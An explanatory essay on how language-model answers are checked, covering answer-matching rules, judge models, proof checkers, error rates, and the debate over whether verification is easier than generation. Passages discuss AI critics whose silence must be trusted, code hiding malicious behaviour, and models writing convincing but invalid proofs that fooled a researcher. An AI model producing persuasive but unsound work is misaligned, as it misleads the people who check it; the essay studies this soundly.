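# Does checking a language model's answers require reasoning? Verifier models, step-by-step checking and formal proof

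## What does it mean to check a model's answer against ground truth?

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. People ask these models questions that have right and wrong answers, in mathematics, programming, medicine and other fields, and the models get some of them wrong. Wrong answers often read as fluently as right ones, so a model's answers need to be checked. Human checking is slow and expensive, so verifiers now do much of it. A verifier is any program or model that takes a problem and a proposed answer and returns a verdict or a score.

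A verifier usually receives a written solution and a final answer. Writing out the solution affects how well the model itself performs. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. One of their models solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its working first, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly. Some developers explicitly separate the working from the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a template to have the model put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A verifier can then check the answer alone or the working as well.

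### One problem and four solutions

Suppose we ask a model four times how many positive integers up to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Adding these counts six numbers twice (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90), so the correct answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

- Solution A adds 33 and 20, leaves out the overlap, and gives 53.
- Solution B goes through the steps above and gives 47.
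- Solution C wrongly includes zero among the multiples of 3 and again among the multiples of 15, though not among the multiples of 5. It computes 34 + 20 − 7. The two mistakes cancel, and it gives 47.
- Solution D has the same working as B but ends with the words "forty-seven".

### Ground truth, reference answer and verdict

Ground truth is whether an answer is actually correct, regardless of what any checker returns. If only the final answer counts, A is wrong and B, C and D are right. A reference answer is a stored answer that someone believes is correct, in this case "47". The verdict is what the verifier returns for a particular response. In a well-run check all three agree, but this isn't guaranteed.

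Many papers call the stored answer itself the "ground truth", which hides the possibility that it is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the test with the help of models. They confirmed 668 questions as originally published, corrected some part of another 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty item concerned a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what share of proposals is accepted when the same model plays both parts. The stored answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware introduces small numerical differences, but the method itself gives exactly 1, so models that answered correctly were marked wrong. On the revised test, leading models scored 7 to 10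 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or the stored answer had contained an error.

Answer keys in mathematics also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. For the much easier GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of problems had serious errors. We would expect this difference if writing a reliable answer key takes the same skill as answering the questions.

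### The kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is a rule that extracts the final answer from a response and checks whether it matches a reference answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, does this for GSM8K by comparing the last number in the response with the reference answer. DeepSeek-AI asked for the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it.

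Much then depends on what counts as "the same". A rule that compares characters accepts solutions B and C and rejects D, because "forty-seven" is not "47". It would also treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different, an example from *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), and "2 hours" and "120 minutes", an example from *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025). More careful rules convert both answers to a common form before comparing them, but someone has to anticipate and write each conversion. FrontierMath avoids part of the problem by having the model submit a short Python function that returns the answer as a number or an algebraic object.

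When the answer is a program, the verifier can run it on a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with the output it should produce, and the code passes or fails. A short function can similarly check whether a response follows some instructions about its form, such as a minimum number of words. Code can also settle the divisibility problem, since a loop through the numbers from 1 to 100 can count the multiples of 3 or 5 and get 47 with no special treatment of the overlap. But this solves the problem again by brute force, without examining anyone's solution.

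A proof checker takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both in a formal language such as Lean, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. It needs no answer key, so Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, could ask AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026, for which no stored answers could exist. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Submissions are checked by Comparator, which Lean's developers designed to withstand attempts to cheat. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which somebody has to translate from the original conjecture. AI translated 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

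The remaining verifiers are models that judge answers. A discriminative verifier outputs a score directly. The one Cobbe and colleagues trained takes a problem and a candidate solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. A generative verifier writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Either kind can assess the final answer as a whole or check the solution step by step. Judging models are more flexible than rules. One of them might well accept "forty-seven" without anyone having written a conversion for it, and if it reads the working it might notice the stray zero in solution C, though nothing in its construction ensures that it will.

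### Checking with and without the reference answer

Reference-based verification uses a reference answer to check a model's response, while reference-free verification checks the response without one. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reference-free verifier as one that computes its output from the question *q* and the response *r* alone, and a reference-based verifier as one that also takes the reference answer *a*.

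The test set for verifiers of the second type has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people labelled every response as correct or not, and a verifier's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match those labels. The labels are rightly separate from the reference answers, which the verifier receives as input. When the reference answers were hidden, the accuracy of one strong judge, Qwen3-32B, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

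A set of program tests serves as a reference answer, since somebody had to establish the expected outputs beforehand, and Gupta and Joshi class it with answer keys for that reason. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reserves "reference-free" for methods that use no reference answer for the question at hand and no separately trained judge, and that leave the original model's weights unchanged. In the more common, wider sense, a trained judge is also reference-free as long as nobody shows it the answer. The wider sense is more convenient for asking where the reasoning happens, because it depends only on whether the solution was already available when the checking began.

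### What people use the verdicts for

The most familiar use of checking against ground truth is to measure how well models perform. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of checking the answers, and a model's score is the share of its answers that the verifier accepts. On FrontierMath, for instance, a model gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

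Verdicts can also improve the answers that a user gets. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers to the same problem, a verifier scores each, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. *V-STaR* (2024) and some other papers call this "best-of-k". Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. The verifier generally has to be reference-free, because a system that already had the right answer could return it without selecting among samples.

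The result of a check can be used as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, tries things, receives a number for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* introduced, that number comes from an automatic check. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*). *Tulu 3* used rewards of 10 and 0, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following.

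DeepSeek-AI had the policy produce 16 outputs for each question and compared them with one another. Each output's reward *r* becomes an "advantage",

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Solutions A to D can serve as a group of four. A rule that compares characters with "47" gives them rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, and the advantages come out as −1, +1, +1 and −1. Training on these numbers reinforces the faulty working in C exactly as strongly as the sound working in B, and it discourages D, which is correct, as strongly as A. The scale of the procedure also explains why no human could do the marking. DeepSeek-AI's run had 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or more than five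 million responses to check.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The rejection of solution D is a false negative. A false positive would occur if a response to the same problem ended "so the total is 53, not 47". A rule that takes the last number would find 47 and accept the response, even though its answer is 53.

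The table gives invented counts for such a rule after it has checked 100 answers, of which 60 are in fact correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48 | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 2 (false positives) | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 48 out of 50, or 96%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. A benchmark using this rule would report 50% accuracy for the model when the true figure is 60%.

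Precision depends on the mix of answers as well as on the verifier. The rule in the table accepts 5% of wrong answers (2 of 40) and 80% of correct ones. If those rates hold for 1,000 answers to much harder problems, of which only 60 are correct, the rule accepts 48 correct answers and 47 wrong ones, so its precision is just over one half. A verifier that seems trustworthy on easy problems can therefore be unreliable on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same. How often real checkers accept wrong answers or reject correct ones varies a great deal with what they check.

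Solution C is hard to classify this way. If only the final answer matters, C is correct and a verifier should accept it. But Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use "false positive" for a right answer reached by unsound reasoning. They sorted such faults in one model's output into six types, and C belongs with the type they call numerical coincidence. Their example is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which happens to be right. Gupta and Joshi leave it to the designer to decide whether to reward correct answers or valid reasoning. The usual and simpler convention is to keep "false positive" for wrong final answers and to describe C as a correct answer with faulty working.

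The four solutions require different kinds of checking. A checker who has the reference answer, "47", can reject A and accept B without doing any arithmetic, although somebody did the arithmetic to get the 47. Accepting D requires knowing that a word and a numeral name the same number. Finding the fault in C requires following the working. A verifier reasons, in a sense that experiments can test, if it works out whether the answer follows from the problem. The evidence that it does this is that its verdicts stay right when the wording, format and source of the answer change. Which of these four verdicts can a verifier reach without working the problem out?

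## Why does checking seem to require reasoning?

The reference answer settles solutions A, B and D with little or no work. Without it, a verifier seems to have no choice but to do the problem. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whether an answer is correct depends on its content, meaning what it states and what the problem asks, and not on its form.
2. A bare final value, such as "47", carries no evidence that it is the right value.
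3. A checker without the reference answer has only two other sources of evidence: its own derivation, or a derivation that came with the answer.

Deriving an answer and following a derivation are both ways to work out whether the answer follows from the problem. If all three premises hold, checking requires reasoning.

### Content, form and bare values

The premise about content is the safest of the three. "47" and "forty-seven" share no characters but are equally correct, while "47" and "46" look almost alike and only one of them is right. In some tasks, correctness does depend on form. If the instruction is to write at least 200 words, a verifier only has to count them. Form may also correlate with correctness. If a model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones, a verifier could beat guessing by looking at length, but this would stop working if someone shortened the wrong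 answers.

Language models can depend on phrasing even when they are solving problems. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) describe models that misapply familiar strategies to problems that are simple in meaning but phrased in unfamiliar ways. To test whether the phrasing caused the errors, they rewrote the failed questions, without changing their meaning, using sentence patterns from questions the models had answered correctly. They attribute the errors to a brittle link between surface form and internal representation rather than to gaps in mathematical competence. A model with this weakness could plausibly show it when checking answers too.

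Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* supports the premise about bare values for competition problems with short answers. Kim argues that without the answer key, checking a proposed answer is almost as hard as producing one, because the checker lacks the derivation, which would help most. But the problem and the answer together determine whether the answer is correct, so the derivation cannot add any information about its correctness. It can only save computation, by giving the checker intermediate results that would take a long time to work out. A checker with unlimited computing power would not need a derivation, but real checkers have limits, so the premise is a claim about how much computation checking takes.

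### Certificates

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take, has well-known counterexamples to this claim about effort. One is the problem of writing 8051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone who tries the primes in order fails 22 times before finding that 83 divides it. Someone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how the factors were found. The gap becomes enormous for larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

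A certificate is extra material supplied with an answer that makes it cheap to check. Complexity theorists use certificates to define NP, a class of yes-or-no questions such as "does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 100?" A type of question belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure *V* such that, for every instance *x*,

the answer to *x* is yes ⇔ there is a certificate *c* for which *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts,

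where the length of *c* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. For the question about 8051, the number 83 is a certificate. P is the class of questions that some procedure can answer within the same kind of time limit from *x* alone. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for some questions checking a certificate is feasible and answering without one is not.

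So the premise about bare values is false for factoring. It is also false for solving an equation, because the checker can substitute the proposed value and see whether the two sides are equal. We can't check "47" this way.

The divisibility problem asks for a count, which can't be checked by substitution. A list of the 47 multiples of 3 or 5 would prove that there are at least 47. To confirm that none is missing, the checker would also have to examine the other 53 numbers, so checking the list would take as much work as counting from scratch. If the range ran up to 10³⁰, nobody could write the list down, but the derivation would hardly grow, because it would still take three divisions, an addition and a subtraction. The useful certificate for this problem is the derivation itself, and a checker has to follow its steps.

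Formally, the question "is the count 47?" does belong to NP, because every question in P does. The checker can ignore the certificate, solve the problem and compare its answer with 47. As the three premises imply, checking takes little computation here only because solving the problem does.

Tasks vary greatly in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives Sudoku as a case where solving is slow and checking is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Wei's example of the other extreme is a made-up diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and would take years to test. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of program tests beforehand. The reasoning is then done earlier, and often by a different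 person.

The third premise, that a checker must derive the answer or follow a derivation, needs two qualifications even where no certificate exists. First, rejecting an answer can take less work than either. An answer of 120 is impossible because the range has only 100 numbers, and an answer of 30 is impossible because there are 33 multiples of 3 alone. Both 46 and 47 pass these tests, so the tests can rule out some wrong answers but can't confirm the right one.

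The other qualification is that deriving an answer may not be enough to check one. If a problem has one right value, a checker who has found it can compare it with the model's answer. But some problems, such as writing a proof or a program, have many right answers, and the checker's own solution doesn't settle whether a different one is also correct. Kim makes the related point that a trained solver only has to produce some of the correct solutions, whereas a trained verifier has to recognise all of them.

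### Why a flaw is easier to certify than its absence

Solution C reaches 47 through two errors that cancel. If a critic writes, "Zero is not a positive integer, so 34 should be 33," that remark is a certificate, because anyone can confirm it by looking at one line. No remark of similar length would show that solution B is sound. For that, a checker has to go through every line and also ask whether one is missing. Solution A, for example, correctly adds 33 and 20 to get 53 but leaves out a subtraction.

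A critic who claims that an answer has a flaw only has to point to one bad step, but a claim that it has no flaws covers everything that could have gone wrong. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), relies on the first kind of claim being easier to check. If a model writes a whole code base, Leike says, people will struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can much more easily judge whether it is one. He sums this up as the principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

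The more possibilities a checker has to rule out, the harder it is to establish that there is no flaw. A written solution has a limited number of lines, and if each is simple enough to check alone, reading them all is tedious but manageable. A formal proof is a certificate of this kind. In ordinary mathematical writing, one line often stands for many steps that the author considered obvious, so checking each line can be a small problem in itself. Although a single input that makes a program crash proves that it has a bug, no number of successful runs proves that it has none, because the possibilities include every input it might ever receive.

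The class co-NP is the reverse of NP: its questions have short certificates for "no" answers. One example is "Does this program give the right output for every input up to a certain length?", since a single bad input proves that the answer is no. Whether every question in co-NP also has short certificates for "yes" is an open problem, and most researchers expect that some do not. But some do, even when "yes" means that something doesn't exist. Proving that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself seems to require trying every candidate, but number theorists know how to write short certificates that a number is prime.

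### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

Many alignment researchers hope to delegate research to AI systems and check the results, so it matters a lot to them whether checking is easier than producing. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argued that the intuition that checking is easier comes from thinking about problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. He found the remaining claim, that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", much less impressive.

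Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. In this example, checking an answer is harder than producing one.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the example depends on borderline cases. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. The person who asked for the sand can avoid this by asking for a taller pile. Likewise, if it is unclear whether a submitted program halts, the checker can ask for one where the answer is clear.

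Wentworth replied that the difficulty was adversaries, and that borderline cases were only one form of it. A checker has to handle any input, including those someone has searched for because they will fool it. Asking for another attempt doesn't help when a bad submission already looks fine. He also thought everyday examples of easy checking were misleading, because people tend to choose tasks that are easy to check and the standards are low. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem.

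Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he thought delegation only requires a meaningful probability of catching a fault. In his view, verification is hard because a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. A second AI system can do that search, he argued, because a correct claim that some code is vulnerable is usually easy to confirm. He asked for counterexamples in which a person would find a real vulnerability very hard to verify even after someone had pointed it out.

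Wentworth answered that we wouldn't expect to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence. If juries are unreliable, there must be situations where one lawyer correctly identifies a flaw in the other's case and an ordinary person can't confirm it. A commenter objected that juries could be unreliable for other reasons, such as not knowing or not following the criteria the court gives them.

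Christiano replied that the question was one of degree, so researchers could investigate it. They can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or a hundred hours, or that only an expert can confirm. In software, they can also confirm a flaw without following anyone's argument, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

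This seems a good answer to the charge that nobody would notice the counterexamples, at least for software. But the contest is limited evidence, because humans wrote the entries and Christiano asked whether a slightly superhuman AI could do better. Easy confirmation also doesn't deal with what a commenter in the same thread called the harder part. If an AI reports a problem, we fix it and ask again, and the loop ends when the AI reports nothing. We then have to take its silence as evidence that no flaw remains. Critics make that conclusion more credible only to the extent that they would have found and reported a flaw if there had been one.

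Another commenter suggested that the two sides were defending different claims: that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and that finding a noteworthy case is harder than confirming it. Both claims are probably true.

### What the halting example leaves out

Several commenters thought the halting example was faulty. One wrote that in complexity theory, verifying means checking a proof that accompanies the solution, and Wentworth's program writer supplies no proof. A checker could demand a program together with a proof that it halts, and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter noted that the simplest programs need almost no proof. A program with no loops or recursion (functions that call themselves) will clearly halt.

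A third commenter preferred the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. It is easy to make a large semiprime by multiplying two primes, but very hard to recognise one, because the checker has to factor it. The difficulty of checking depends on what the producer supplies. To check the claim that 8051, a small semiprime, is one, we have to find its factors, unless we also receive 83 and 97, in which case we only multiply them and confirm that each is prime.

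Another commenter pointed out that the example also changes what "generate" means. In the usual comparison, someone poses a problem and the generator looks for a solution, whereas Wentworth's generator chooses the object that the checker has to judge. Checking a model's answers is mostly like the usual comparison because the user sets the question. A model asked to count multiples of 3 or 5 can't substitute an easier problem. However, it chooses its own working and can make it easy or hard to follow.

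Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), where he said that most household goods are bad in ways that buyers don't notice and would have paid to avoid. In the comments he gave examples of real-world problems that he places outside NP. One is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. He wrote that even a mathematical proof wouldn't help him, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. Another involves a large piece of C code from a contractor. Tools can formally verify code, but stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

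One reply separated these cases from hard computation. Counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, for example, is a precise mathematical question with a simple but extremely slow method (try every combination), and researchers generally believe that verifying a proposed count is hard too. For the refrigerator, nobody can describe even a slow procedure that would give the answer. The distinction is useful for questions with a ground truth. The divisibility problem belongs with the counting task, since it is completely specified and the only difficulty is the amount of computation. The contractor's code is somewhere in between, because the checker has to decide what would count as correct before any certificate can help, and this also takes reasoning.

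### Verifiability and training

The same asymmetry affects which abilities AI systems acquire. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls the two proportional, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
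- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Checking the divisibility problem against the reference answer "47" easily meets the first three conditions. It meets the fourth unless a correct answer is written in an unexpected form. It fails the fifth because an answer is either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging such results over many examples gives a graded score. He explains the law by saying that training works through many small adjustments, and these conditions let a developer make many of them with a clear signal each time.

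As evidence, Wei observes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is suggestive, but as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to mark rarely become popular, so popular benchmarks would mostly be easy to verify whether or not the law were true. "Proportional" is probably best read loosely, since he measures neither quantity.

Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its problems was to fit 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A program can quickly check that a proposed arrangement has no overlaps and measure the outer hexagon's size. That score is enough to guide the search, which only requires comparing arrangements. But this check cannot confirm that no smaller outer hexagon is possible, which is again a claim about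 an absence.

If Wei is right, AI should improve more slowly at work that doesn't meet his conditions, and several writers on alignment think their own field contains a lot of it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He hopes AI systems can do a great deal of that research and so help to automate the more conceptual remainder safely. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute points to tasks where the obvious check is to try the result, which may be unsafe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing over alignment research step by step could end in catastrophe even if no AI system is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), because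 research that is hard to check could be wrong without anyone intending it.

### Convincing proofs and correct proofs

A checker can be fooled even when no one is trying to fool it. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski described giving language models technical problems from his own research. Their proofs looked plausible at first glance, but on close reading one of the steps assumed what the proof was supposed to establish. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs could fool him for a while. OpenAI's later o1 wrote more convincing proofs, and he took longer to find the flaws.

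Demski found this surprising. Most published proofs are written for a fairly broad audience, so a model that has learned to predict them should be good at writing valid steps. He would have expected it to write valid steps, perhaps with a few accidental mistakes, and fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, the models reached the conclusion by using an invalid step. He thought current training was drawing out convincing arguments, for reasons he did not claim to have identified. This is one researcher's impression of a few models, but it fits Wei's fourth condition, which would lead us to expect that training a model on whether its answers seem right to a reader will make them seem more right.

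This observation no longer describes AI mathematics. Models now write proofs that a proof checker accepts, including proofs about conjectures that were open in August 2026. By April 2026, *The fall of the theorem economy* was discussing a different complaint. In it, the mathematician David Bessis argues that AI-written proofs in the formal language Lean can be entirely correct and still give human readers little insight. The proofs remain weak in insight, which no proof checker measures.

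Demski suggested a remedy close to Christiano's. A colleague had predicted that a coming model's proofs would contain flaws too subtle for Demski to find without a team of mathematicians. Demski disagreed, arguing that a good proof is one that people can verify. He could ask for a version that a machine can check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl says some people argue for the same policy, in which mathematicians throw a chatbot's prose proof in the garbage and ask for a formal one that a trusted program can check line by line.

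The argument depends mostly on the premise about bare values, and whether that premise is true depends on what comes with the answer. It is false for 83 × 97, true for "47" alone, and much less of an obstacle for "47" with three lines of working. How carefully the checker must follow the working depends on where the answers come from. A quick reading will catch many accidental mistakes. But if someone has selected the answers because they passed earlier readings, or trained a model to pass them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that a quick reading misses. Checking a factorisation by multiplying doesn't have this weakness, because however hard a model searches for a false factorisation of 8051, the product of the two numbers will not be 8051.

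## Does having the correct answer in hand remove the need to reason?

With the reference answer "47", a verifier only has to decide whether the response gives the same answer, without counting the multiples of 3 or 5 itself. This comparison is often easy enough for a short program to make millions of times. But people and models can write the same answer in many ways, and deciding whether two answers are the same can itself be a mathematical problem.

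### How a rule-based checker works

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, describe the task as one function inside another:

verdict = ψ(ε(*q*, *r*), *a*).

The inner function, ε, takes the question *q* and the response *r* and extracts the final answer. The outer function, ψ, returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference answer *a*, and 0 otherwise. In a rule-based checker, both functions are ordinary code, usually with a step in between that tidies up the two answers.

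**Extraction.** The code looks for a box, a phrase such as "the answer is", or the last number in the response. Long responses make this harder because they contain intermediate results and abandoned answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. A rule that reads the box extracts "forty-seven" from solution D, while one that takes the last number extracts the last numeral in the working, perhaps the 6 that was subtracted.

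The code then normalises the answer by removing whatever shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and formatting commands from LaTeX, the markup language in which models usually write mathematics. It won't convert "forty-seven" to "47" unless it has a rule for number words.

Code commonly compares what is left of the two answers in one of three ways. It can check that the characters are identical. It can read both answers as numbers and check that they are close enough. Or it can pass both to a computer algebra library such as SymPy, which simplifies the difference between the two expressions and checks whether it is zero.

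| Comparison | 0.5 against 1/2 | 2√2 against √8 | "forty-seven" against 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As text | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| As numbers | Accept | Accept, within a tolerance | No number to read |
| Symbolically | Accept | Accept | Reject (the hyphen may be read as a minus sign) |

Practical checkers combine these methods. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that extracts the answer after the reasoning, parses it, and accepts it if the resulting text matches the reference answer. If the text doesn't match, the checker uses Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker from the company Hugging Face. The developers found that they had to put the reference answer in a box before parsing it, because parsing it directly could change the expression.

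### How often rules reject correct answers

On mathematics with short answers, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had models answer 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each response agreed with the reference answer, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran three popular checkers on one strong model's responses. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower, and much lower on a fifth set, WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

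| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The Verl checker mostly compares text, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4. These are the same angle, but seeing this requires knowing that the question is about angles and that π/4 is in radians. Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems that only those models solve, with answers that the rules fail to match. If so, a benchmark that keeps the same checker for years will increasingly understate how good the models are.

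In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers without using any model's responses. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Each checker then compared the rewritten answers with the originals. Every rejection is a false negative because the meaning hasn't changed, so the test needs no labelling. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the kinds each checker is supposed to handle. Two of the four were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they gave different results on half of the pairs. A model's benchmark score therefore depends partly on settings that papers almost never report.

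Most of these failures had little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures with Math-Verify's default settings. Others were closer to the examples in the table above. A checker from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, which tidies up text before comparing it, rejected 25% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals and 35% of those involving square roots. Math-Verify, with its default settings, rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets. We shouldn't expect the same rates in practice, since models don't produce all these variants equally often.

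*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 real answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and had two other models recheck them. Both models judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models about one. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses, and it doesn't measure how often the checker errs. In the invented table in the first section, the rule rejected 12 of the 60 correct answers, or 20%, while 12 of its 50 rejections, or 24%, were mistaken. If a model gets nearly everything right, most rejections can be mistaken even when the checker seldom errs.

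The most common cause of errors in this collection was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into 31 subcategories. Many would be easy to fix individually, but their variety helps explain why programmers keep having to add rules.

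The errors also slow down training. At one point early in a training run, the checker marked every response wrong for half of the questions, while the models used for labelling did so for only 35%. When all the responses to a question get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

### When rules accept wrong answers

Another of Xin's four checkers compares answers as text, then as numbers, then symbolically. In the numerical stage it accepts an answer *x* if it is within 0.01% of the reference answer *a*:

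|*x* − *a*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*a*|.

A tolerance like this helps when a model rounds a decimal, but it is a mistake when the answer is a count. Xin gave the checker answers that were off by one. The checker rejected them all when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more.

Suppose we extend the divisibility problem to the numbers up to 100,000. The correct count is 33,333 + 20,000 − 6,666 = 46,667. Someone who wrongly includes zero gets 46,668, which the checker accepts, as it would 46,671. Rejecting these answers requires the information that the question asks for a whole number, which the two values being compared don't provide.

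### Models that judge whether two answers match

Several groups have instead trained small language models to do the matching. The models learn to reproduce verdicts that people or larger models have already given.

For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people reviewed the training examples where the two labels differed, along with the harder mathematics problems. To teach the verifier to recognize equivalent answers, the researchers generated three to five equivalent versions of each mathematical reference answer and varied the sentence announcing the answer in more than a thousand ways. The xVerify models give a verdict without first writing an analysis. On mathematics questions in the test set, Math-Verify gave the right verdict 86.7% of the time, and the smallest xVerify model did so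 94.6% of the time.

It is less clear whether such a model has learned to judge equivalence in general or only patterns specific to its training data. Chen and colleagues also tested it on datasets left out of its training. On mathematics, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is more informative here than accuracy, fell from 93.7% to 80.0% for the smallest xVerify model. It fell from 95.3% to 87.9% for GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. The new questions were evidently harder for both, but the small model's score fell almost twice as much, which suggests that some of its skill was specific to the data it had seen. The score of an xVerify model with 14 billion parameters fell less than GPT-4o's.

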